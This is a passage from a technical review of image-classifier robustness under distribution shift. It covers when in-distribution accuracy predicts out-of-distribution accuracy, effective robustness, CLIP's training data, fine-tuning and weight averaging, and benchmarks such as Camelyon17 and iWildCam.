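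The number of pixels can therefore be a misleading value for d. If the models' weights and the plausible shifts both lie within the same 100 directions, the last row of the table applies, even for images with 100,000 pixels. Real lines as tight as the one for ImageNet-V2 suggest that models and shift are not entangled in this way there. A stress test that someone designs around a known weakness is closer to the aimed case. (Data from outside the training distribution can also break independence, but in a helpful way, since a model trained on it may have learned something about Δ.)

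### When noise changes shape

Even a shift chosen independently of the models can break the linear trend. The setup above assumes equal, independent noise in every coordinate, but in real images some features vary more than others, and neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ, which describes both effects, a linear classifier's probit accuracy becomes θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ).

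If the shift multiplies the mean by α and the whole covariance matrix by γ², every linear classifier's probit accuracy changes by the factor α/γ. The line is then exact in any number of dimensions. But suppose the shift adds independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate. A classifier's probit accuracy then falls by the factor

√(θᵀΣθ / (θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²)),

which depends on θ unless all the original noise was equal and independent. Classifiers that rely on features with little natural noise lose the most.

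Miller and colleagues simulated such a case with 500 coordinates, 490 with a noise variance of 0.5 and ten with a variance of 0.005. The shift adds random noise, which increases each variance by 0.125. A classifier that uses only the 490 noisier coordinates keeps 89% of its probit-transformed accuracy, while one that uses only the ten low-noise coordinates keeps 20%. If both have 90% ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies are 87% and 60%, so a shift that only adds random noise can produce a large vertical spread.

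The quiet coordinates are also very useful on the original data. With these settings, the best classifier for ID data typically has about 99% ID accuracy but only about 72% OOD accuracy, so the noise also creates a conflict between ID and OOD accuracy. In the simulation, the logistic and ridge regression models that did well OOD had a stronger penalty on large weights, which discourages heavy reliance on a few quiet coordinates. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) proves that the usual relation can also break when a model fits noisy labels exactly and the data have many irrelevant dimensions.

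Miller and colleagues tested this part of the theory on real networks by adding two kinds of noise of similar strength to the CIFAR-10 test images. One was independent at every pixel, and the other had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. For the same collection of models, R-squared was 0.44 with the independent noise and 0.93 with the matched noise.

The result supports the covariance condition. A restricted range of ID accuracy can't explain it, because both plots use the same models with the same ID scores. But this is only one comparison, and R-squared would also rise if the matched noise gave a steeper line with the same scatter around it. The R-squared of 0.93 is also well below the 0.99 or more found on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, so matching the pixel covariance doesn't remove all the scatter.

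The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on the features that earlier layers compute, even though the whole network is not linear in the pixels. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* checks the condition on these features, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with independent pixel noise. It uses cosine similarity to compare the features' class means and covariances on clean images with those on noisy images. The similarity is 1 if only their scale has changed.

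After adaptation, the average similarity across architectures rose from 0.69 to about 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to about 0.97 for the covariances. The change in scale then predicted a slope of about 0.75, and the fitted slopes for two adaptation methods were 0.76 and 0.78. These results fit the theory well and may explain why adaptation brings scattered networks back to a line.

The argument still has a gap, because the theorem covers many linear classifiers on one set of features, whereas each network has its own features. Different networks share a line only if the ratio α/γ is the same in all of them. The predicted slope varied between architectures, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. For networks with 94% ID accuracy, that alone would scatter OOD accuracy by about 2 points, so the alignment of the features does not explain how tight the lines are.

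### An exact line across network sizes

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) prove that, for a narrower set of models, an exact line still exists when the shape of the covariance changes. Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The models are again random-feature networks that predict a number, here with normally distributed inputs and a noisy linear target.

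Let N be the number of hidden units and n the number of training examples, both large, with N greater than n and no penalty on large weights. Their formulas for squared error then reduce to

ID error = B + V · n/(N − n)

OOD error = B′ + V′ · n/(N − n).

The four constants depend on the data and the shift but not on N. Both errors change with N only through the factor that also appears in Lee and colleagues' formula for disagreement, so eliminating that factor gives a straight line with slope V′/V.

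Tripuraneni and colleagues also work out the slope of the line. They call a shift hard if it puts more weight on directions in which the training inputs varied little, since the model has learned least about these. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope in squared error is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. They find the same pattern for ImageNet classifiers, with a slope above 1 on a greyscale version and below 1 on the rebuilt test set with the most frequently picked images. That match is only suggestive, because a classifier slope can be above 1 in percentage points and below 1 on the probit scale, as it is for ImageNet-V2.

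The line bends strongly when there are fewer hidden units than training examples, and slightly when training penalises large weights. More importantly for underspecification, these formulas average the error over random draws of the hidden weights and the training data. They describe how the average network of one size compares with the average network of another, and say nothing about differences between networks of the same size. D'Amour and colleagues looked at those differences in the same kind of model and found the vulnerability to aimed shifts. (Ben Adlam is an author of both papers.)

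### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra study which images each model gets right, and make no assumption about the distribution of pixels or the form of the models. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and are perfectly ordered, meaning that each one gets right every image that a weaker one does. The second model then gets right everything the first does, plus another 10% of all the images, and the third adds 10% more.

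The size of each band may change on new data. The three points stay on a line if both bands grow or shrink by the same factor, but not if one grows and the other disappears. A line therefore needs nearly ordered models and a shift that does not change the bands too unevenly. Mania and Sra give examples showing that neither condition is enough alone.

| Models | Shift | ID accuracies | OOD accuracies | Middle model's distance from the line through the other two |
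|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly ordered | Very uneven | 60%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 90%, 90% | 20 points |
| Independent errors on ID data | No larger than ImageNet-V2 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 65%, 57%, 83% | 16 points |
| Perfectly ordered | No larger than ImageNet-V2 | 60%, 70%, 80% | Not fixed | At most 5.5 points |

They measured both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. In every pair, the weaker model was right where the stronger one was wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, and for about three quarters of the pairs the figure was below 5%. To measure the shift, for every group of three models, they compared how common each pattern of right and wrong answers was in the two test sets. Each pattern was between 0.69 and 1.38 times as common on ImageNet-V2 as on the original test set, give or take less than one percentage point.

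If the weaker model gets up to 5% of images right that the stronger one gets wrong, these figures place all three models in the example within 4.2 points of a single line. The 66 real models cover a far wider range of accuracies. Their largest distance from a line is 4.4 points on the ordinary scale, but only 1 point when the line is fitted on the probit scale. Two straight pieces fit almost as well as the probit line, which suggests that the probit scale may be a convenient way to describe a gentle bend rather than a law. The guarantee is weak on CIFAR-10.1 because some rare patterns became much more common there.

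The same figures limit the vertical spread. Suppose two models have equal ID accuracy, with 5% of the images classified correctly only by the first and another 5% only by the second. On ImageNet-V2, one of these sets could shrink to 3.45% of the data and the other grow to 6.9%. The models' OOD accuracies would then differ by about 3.5 points, plus a small allowance. Underspecification therefore appears in average accuracy only if equally accurate models succeed on different images and the shift makes one kind of image more common than the other.

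Mania and Sra do not know why the models are so similar. The cause could be the training data, the kinds of models people build, or something else, so it is unclear when their conditions will hold.

### What can be checked

For a developer with a new dataset, these conditions differ in how easy they are to check:

- Whether models are nearly ordered requires only labelled ID data.
- Whether the covariance of the raw inputs has changed shape requires only unlabelled data from the new source.
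- Whether the class means have kept their direction, or the patterns of right and wrong answers have changed evenly, requires labels from the new source. With enough of those, the developer could simply measure the accuracies.
- Whether the shift is independent of the models has no direct test. It is a judgement about how the new data arose and what the models rely on.

Miller and colleagues accept that neither their theory nor the earlier skill model can predict which real datasets will give a line. The covariance check is the most useful one before labels are available. Added noise whose covariance has a different shape from the data's is a reason to expect scatter, but matching covariances are only weak evidence for a line, because they do not show whether a background that used to appear with cows now appears with camels.

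## Effective robustness and what moves a model off the line

In Miller and colleagues' theory, a model pretrained on other data can lie above the line. Some large image models do lie above it. What these models imply for underspecification depends on how we measure their distance from the line and why they lie above it.

### Effective and relative robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares the robustness of models with different ID accuracies. In its example, model A has 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, and model B has 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while A's drops 5.

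Their solution is to compare each model with a baseline β, a curve fitted to ordinary models that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

Effective robustness is the model's residual in percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues fit the baseline on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100% much as the probit scale does.

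For example, the ImageNet-V2 accuracy line from Baek and colleagues, with slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309, predicts 68.7% accuracy for model A and 81.7% for model B. A's effective robustness is therefore +6.3 points and B's is −5.7.

Relative robustness is the plain gain in OOD accuracy from an intervention. If f′ is the model f after some change in training, then

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f.

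If such a change turned A into B, τ would be +1 point even though effective robustness had fallen by 12 points. Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should have positive values of both.

### Two hundred ImageNet models

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluates 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These include 78 standard models and 86 that use a technique intended to improve robustness, such as adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Another 30 models learned from much more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

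On natural shifts, which use unmodified images, the standard models' ID accuracy predicted their OOD accuracy well, with an R-squared of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. Most robustness techniques gave little or no effective robustness on these shifts. Robustness to artificial changes also hardly carried over to natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

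Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on extra data, but extra data did not always help.

| Model | Training data beyond standard ImageNet | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Images from 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images (JFT) | 1.1 |
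| ResNet-101 | 300 million images (JFT) | −0.23 |

These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, instead of the 8.6 that the baseline predicts. Sampling error on 10,000 images is nearly a point either way, so this 1.1-point difference is only just distinguishable from zero.

Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of the images in each class, and on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 did not. More data of the same kind therefore moves a model along the line, and if extra data moves a model off the line, the cause must be something other than the amount of data.

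Adversarially trained models show why relative robustness matters. One video-based test takes a model's accuracy on a chosen frame as its ID accuracy, then scores the model on the worst frame nearby. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5. On average, the adversarially trained models did better on the worst frames than their ID accuracy would predict, but the ResNet-50s did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50.

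Whether a robustness technique helps also depends on the shift. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions, a combination of two data-augmentation methods had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points, and its relative robustness was +5.7 points, so here OOD accuracy did improve.

### What the residual depends on

Effective robustness is a residual, so it depends on the scale of the axes, the models behind the baseline and the choice of ID test set. Because of the scale, random guessing can lift a model above the line. On Baek and colleagues' accuracy line for CIFAR-10.2, which has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 83.6% OOD accuracy. The table shows what happens when this model guesses at random on a growing share of the images. When it guesses on half of them, its accuracy is 0.5 × 95%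 + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5% ID and, by the same calculation, 46.8% OOD. The line predicts only 40.6% OOD, so the model now has an effective robustness of about 6 points, although it is much less accurate on both tests than before.

| Share of random answers | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy from the line | Effective robustness (points) | Relative robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
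| 0% | 95.0% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 73.8% | 65.2% | 58.0% | +7.2 | −18.4 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 46.8% | 40.6% | +6.2 | −36.8 |
| 75% | 31.3% | 28.4% | 25.4% | +3.0 | −55.2 |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% | −0.2 | −73.6 |

When accuracies are plotted as ordinary percentages, the mixtures form a straight line between the original model and pure guessing. The probit line becomes a curve that lies below the mixtures. If the baseline were instead a straight line on these axes through the same two endpoints, every mixture would have an effective robustness of zero.

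The baseline can be piecewise linear. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score close to chance on it, while for better models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fit two linear pieces that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy, because a single line would give many ordinary models large residuals.

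The choice of baseline models matters just as much. Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline to standard models only, so the average effective robustness of those models is about zero by construction. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) instead fitted one line to models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (captioned images from the web) or on a mixture of the two. Against this baseline, ordinary ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of −9.5 points on ImageNet-R. Published values are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

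### Pretrained and zero-shot models

Developers can fine-tune a pretrained network, which means training it further on data from a new task, or apply it to that task zero-shot, without the further training.

Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS were more accurate than networks trained from scratch, but stayed on the same line. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam-WILDS, the pretrained networks followed a different line. They suggest this difference may arise because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which could help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, all taken from overhead. They did not test this explanation.

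Zero-shot models departed more clearly from the CIFAR-10.2 line. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, restricting the answers to the matching classes. The networks' results fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two test sets. This makes sense because the networks were trained on neither dataset, so their training did not favour the original one. They still did somewhat worse on CIFAR-10.2, so part of the usual drop is probably due to its pictures being harder for current models.

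The best-known zero-shot model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. A developer writes a short description of each class, and CLIP assigns an image to the class whose description matches it best. Its accuracy falls by about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. Miller and colleagues found that CLIP lay well above the line on all the natural ImageNet shifts they tested, but only slightly above it on CIFAR-10.2.

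CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the written class descriptions, and the matching objective.

To isolate the effect of captions on CLIP's robustness, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs with their text and another to predict class labels from the same photographs. The network trained on captions stayed roughly on the ordinary ImageNet line, so captions alone did not produce CLIP's robustness.

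Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network used no language model but was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method. They conclude that CLIP's more diverse training images explain nearly all of its robustness.

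The evidence against captions as a cause is good but comes from fairly weak models. The best caption-trained network in the ImageNet experiment had only 31.5% ImageNet accuracy, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP, so the experiment can't rule out that captions matter more at a larger scale.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

A pretrained model can lose effective robustness while its OOD accuracy improves. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tested pretrained networks after every epoch of fine-tuning. Many were BiT networks, pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

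On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness peaked partway through fine-tuning and had vanished by the end. As it declined, ID and OOD accuracy both rose, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts. Networks trained from random weights had no comparable peak, even though they passed through similar ID accuracies, so the peak is not just a product of the scale, unlike the effective robustness of random guessing.

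Larger networks and larger, more diverse pretraining sets gave higher peaks. The learning rate, the loss function and the choice between training all layers and training only the last one made little difference.

How much effective robustness remained at the end depended on the shift. One large BiT network returned to the line on ImageNet-V2 but kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. A model that is on the line for one test set may therefore be off it for another.

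At the peak, the pretrained networks also correctly classified about 10% of the images that every other model in the collection got wrong. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line requires that a weaker model rarely succeeds where a stronger one fails, and these networks violate that condition.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested a BiT network without fine-tuning, by mapping its original classes to ImageNet's. It matched CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. BiT learned from class labels instead of captions, so this result supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion. It also suggests that ordinary pretrained classifiers have a similar advantage, which fine-tuning removes.

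*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies and found that OOD performance was stable across all of them except training only the last layer. Full fine-tuning did best, at 73%, and training only the last layer did worst, at 61%. These figures are levels of OOD performance, not distances from the line, so they don't rule out a loss of effective robustness. Fine-tuning can raise OOD accuracy and still remove a model's advantage over others with the same ID accuracy.

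Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness at high ID accuracy, without success. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a simple method called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the model before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ are the zero-shot weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

with α between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one. Here the second network started from the first, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between them. If fine-tuning changed only the final linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs.

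*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which applies weight averaging to language models, states that the method can raise OOD accuracy without lowering ID accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on LAION and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Average effective robustness over four shifts was −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and +8.3 with weight averaging.

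### More than one in-distribution test set

ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP. Shi and colleagues show that the choice of dataset for the horizontal axis can change which models look robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis was ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

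In both plots, the models that look robust were not trained on the dataset on the horizontal axis. Their accuracy on that dataset is relatively low, so the baseline predicts a low OOD accuracy, and they exceed that prediction.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training dataset:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

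Adding a second ID test set replaces the line with a plane. Held-out YFCC and LAION images were labeled by matching their captions with ImageNet class names. The table shows how the second test set changes the results for models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both.

| OOD test set | R-squared, ImageNet accuracy only | R-squared, both ID accuracies | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet accuracy only (points) | LAION models' effective robustness, both ID accuracies (points) |
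|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

Averaged over the four test sets, the LAION models' advantage fell from 5.96 points to zero, and the YFCC models' advantage fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The advantage of zero-shot ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2 similarly fell from 3.91 points to 0.56 once ImageNet accuracy was included as well as CIFAR-10 accuracy.

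Some of this reduction is almost guaranteed. If the ImageNet models and the LAION models lie on two parallel lines in both plots, a plane can pass through both lines exactly, because the two ID accuracies together identify a model's group. The near-zero averages for these two groups are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

The 56 models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION are a better test, and their average effective robustness was only 0.16 points. Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION are better still, because they were not used in the fit. The correction removed most of their advantage, reducing average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, but they were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R.

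Weight averaging also kept some of its benefit. The LAION models with averaged weights were still 4.7 points above the plane on average, and 10.2 points above it on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model whose weights were edited after training.

Shi and colleagues show that CLIP's OOD accuracy is largely predictable from its accuracy on both ImageNet and images like those it trained on. If those images include many drawings, accuracy on them already measures part of the ability the OOD test is meant to measure. The correction doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on sketches, so a developer who has to classify sketches should still prefer it to an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

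### Drawings in the training data

Web collections contain many drawings, some of them copies of test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set.

They tested how much such images matter by removing them and retraining CLIP. For every test sketch, they found the closest match in the ImageNet training set and deleted any LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that match was. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%.

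The retrained model had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the ImageNet line predicts about 14% on sketches, but the model still scored some 30 points higher. Near-copies clearly helped, but explained only a small part of the advantage.

After the deletion, CLIP could no longer learn from a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test image, but most other drawings remained, including millions of sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimate that at least 11 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings, remained even after the earlier experiment's most thorough deletion.

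For the new experiment, they labelled images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They accepted only confident classifications, which had a precision of 98% on validation images. This left 57 million natural images from LAION. They also removed images that were in the wrong test set, then trained CLIP from scratch on three collections of equal size.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
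|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions but none on natural images. On most rendition test sets, its accuracy was about 40% of that of a model trained on a random sample. This share was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so at least in that range, adding more natural images did not make up for the missing renditions.

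Training on more photographs still helped, because models then needed far fewer renditions in their training data to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But most of CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions came from training on images in those styles, so these are hardly out-of-distribution tests for CLIP.

This does not explain CLIP's advantage on other shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION data. Web photographs may include more of the odd viewpoints and backgrounds found in ObjectNet. The experiment did not filter for these, so it cannot show how much of that advantage also comes from overlap.

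### Different data or an underspecified pipeline

Two models can have the same ImageNet accuracy and differ by 30 points on sketches. If one trained on ImageNet and the other on LAION, this vertical spread is not underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the models come from different pipelines. To show that CLIP's pipeline is underspecified, one would have to retrain CLIP on the same data and get models that differ under shift.

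The evidence on effective robustness is mostly against underspecification for average accuracy on these shifts. Models trained on the same kind of data tend to fall on the same line, and the large departures come from changing the kind of data. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across random seeds, while Shi and colleagues' LAION models averaged 4.2 points above a line fitted to their whole pool of models.

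Models off the line do refute the broader claim that ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy regardless of how a model was produced. This matters to a developer choosing between downloaded models. If the pipeline includes the choice of pretrained model, it can produce models with similar ImageNet accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

CLIP shows that a network of standard design can recognise both photographs and sketches, but it does not show that the ImageNet data leave room for such a network. That would require an equally robust model in the near-optimal set for ImageNet. The CLIP model in the deletion experiment is outside that set, because it had 68% ImageNet accuracy and good ImageNet networks exceed 80%.

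Weight averaging comes closer to underspecification. All the models between θ₀ and θ₁ come from the same pretraining and fine-tuning data. If several values of α give practically the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracies, a pipeline that chooses α by ID accuracy is underspecified. Ordinary fine-tuning always returns the model at α = 1, so repeating it with new seeds would not reveal the models at other values of α.

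Miller and colleagues' wildlife experiment contains a similar case. Weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights, changed the relation between ID and OOD performance among fine-tuned networks that had the same kinds of pretraining and fine-tuning data. If two values of weight decay give equal ID scores, held-out images from the original cameras cannot show which will work better at a new site.

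## Benchmark shifts where the line weakens, bends or reverses

On Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue images from several hospitals, ID accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between good models. Miller and colleagues trained many networks and random-feature models to detect tumours, then tested them on images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance in this two-class task, to about 95%. If most shifts were like this one, even the strong claim of underspecification would be nearly true.

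### Possible causes of the spread on Camelyon17

The random seed could have caused the scatter, so Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results. If the seed had caused all of it, averaging would have cut the variance of the scatter to a tenth and raised R-squared from 0.40 to about 0.87. R-squared was instead 0.39, so most of the scatter must come from lasting differences between kinds of model. They then changed how they trained the models.

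| Training | R-squared, single runs | R-squared, averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using separate OOD validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With colour augmentation | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The colour augmentation randomly alters the training images to mimic differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue. It raised average OOD accuracy and made the spread much smaller, while ID accuracy stayed high. D'Amour and colleagues expect an underspecified failure to shrink in this way, with little or no loss of ID accuracy, when a developer adds the missing information (here, that stain colour doesn't matter).

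With augmentation, the seed seems to explain most of the remaining scatter. Averaging ten runs raised R-squared from 0.77 to 0.95, close to the value of about 0.97 expected if the seed explained all of the scatter. Miller and colleagues caution that the line may not extend to weaker models, because all the augmented models have fairly high ID accuracy.

Some of the spread may also come from the test set. The dataset comes from only 50 slides, and the OOD test images come from ten of them, all from one hospital. Images from the same slide resemble each other, so thousands of them carry much less information than thousands of independent images.

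Miller and colleagues simulated this with the airplanes and cats in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They filled a test set of 10,000 images by repeatedly distorting a smaller set of originals from each class. R-squared was 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with many. Repetition in the training set mattered less, since R-squared was still 0.89 with two original training images per class. A model that scores 50% on Camelyon17's ten slides does fail on those slides, but the models might rank differently on ten others.

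Newer studies of tissue images report performance losses at new hospitals but give less information about how models differ. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) reports that AUROC was 7% lower at a held-out hospital, on average across architectures, and that retraining with targeted augmentations improved it. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) finds that measuring changes in the input images can give early warning of a performance loss. Because it studies only one model, it can't show whether another model with the same ID score would have lost as much.

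### A vertical line from an easy ID test

The wildlife benchmark iWildCam shows that a poor ID test can produce a vertical spread. Its cameras take pictures in bursts, often of the same animal in the same place. The first version of the benchmark randomly divided the images from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set, so some test images were nearly copies of training images. A later version divided these images by date, and it gave the moderately tight lines in Miller and colleagues' main results.

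On the first version, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between ID and OOD scores. The pretrained networks formed a nearly vertical line, with high ID scores and widely spread OOD scores. Both versions test OOD performance on cameras absent from the training data. A few training settings also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the weaker relation.

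The models that tied on the easy test were probably not equally good at recognising new images from the old cameras. Before concluding that a pipeline is underspecified, a developer should therefore check that the held-out data are really new. (Some near-duplicates remain even in the later version, mostly empty frames that one camera took at similar times of day.)

### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

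Wenzel and colleagues tested how common the line is beyond a few benchmarks and found a clear rising line on only some of 172 pairs of datasets. They compared the ID and OOD accuracy of more than 31,000 networks, fine-tuned from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. They varied the augmentation, the amount of training data (down to ten images per class), and whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer.

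| Pattern | Example | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Train on clip art, test on sketches (DomainNet) | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy |
| Vertical line | Train on sketches, test on photographs (PACS) | ID accuracy nearly equal, OOD accuracy very different |
| Horizontal line | Train on infographics, test on quick drawings (DomainNet) | ID accuracy varies, OOD accuracy always near zero |
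| No clear trend | Train at one camera site, test at another (Terra Incognita) | Both vary, with little relation |

Only the vertical pattern clearly indicates underspecification, because its models tie on ID accuracy. On a horizontal line, all the models fail, so a developer loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong one. A shapeless cloud is harder to interpret because its models differ in ID accuracy and so don't all belong to one near-optimal set. One would have to look at a narrow column of the cloud to find models that tie.

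A vertical line can appear because the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. This may have happened in most of Wenzel and colleagues' vertical cases, where ID accuracy was close to 100%. They argue that the same networks should then do best on every OOD dataset, whereas the networks' ranking looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next.

This reply rules out a fixed ranking of networks, but not differences in ID accuracy that are specific to one dataset and too small to see on the plot. The axes show ordinary accuracy, so networks with 99% and 99.9% ID accuracy look almost identical, although they are 0.76 units apart on the probit scale. On a line with slope 1 on that scale, if the weaker network had 60% OOD accuracy, the stronger one would have 84%. Some vertical patterns could therefore be parts of an ordinary line that look steep on these axes, and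 checking this would require a large ID test set.

The study also includes two models with equal ID accuracy that is not near the ceiling. Averaged over the tasks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, both had an ID error of 12.4%, but their OOD errors were 40.6% and 38.4%, respectively. The difference is modest given the standard error of 0.8 points on each OOD figure, and ViT-B was pretrained on more data.

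Wenzel and colleagues found that ID accuracy still predicted OOD accuracy better than any other measure they computed from ID data, including calibration and accuracy on artificially corrupted images. Those measures added little information beyond ID accuracy. Accuracy on another OOD dataset was a better predictor and did add information, so for someone preparing a model for a new hospital, labelled images from a third hospital are more useful than artificially corrupted ones.

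Wenzel and colleagues conclude that neither underspecification nor a simple line can describe OOD behaviour in general. But they never saw a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, so they infer that raising ID accuracy is still a good strategy.

### Inverse lines, and why surveys can miss them

Teney and colleagues did find falling lines, first on Camelyon17, which Wenzel and colleagues had also used. They took ten DenseNets, a standard type of deep network, trained with different seeds. They kept each network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

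For any one network, the retraining seed made little difference, but as the number of passes changed, ID and OOD accuracy tended to move in opposite directions. These accuracies covered a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues widened it with a diversity method. They trained 24 last layers at a time and penalised them for responding to the same features, much as *Predicting is not Understanding* did for whole models. The resulting 24,000 classifiers covered a far wider range and clearly showed OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose. For some networks, the two rose together at lower ID accuracies, so OOD accuracy peaked before ID accuracy did.

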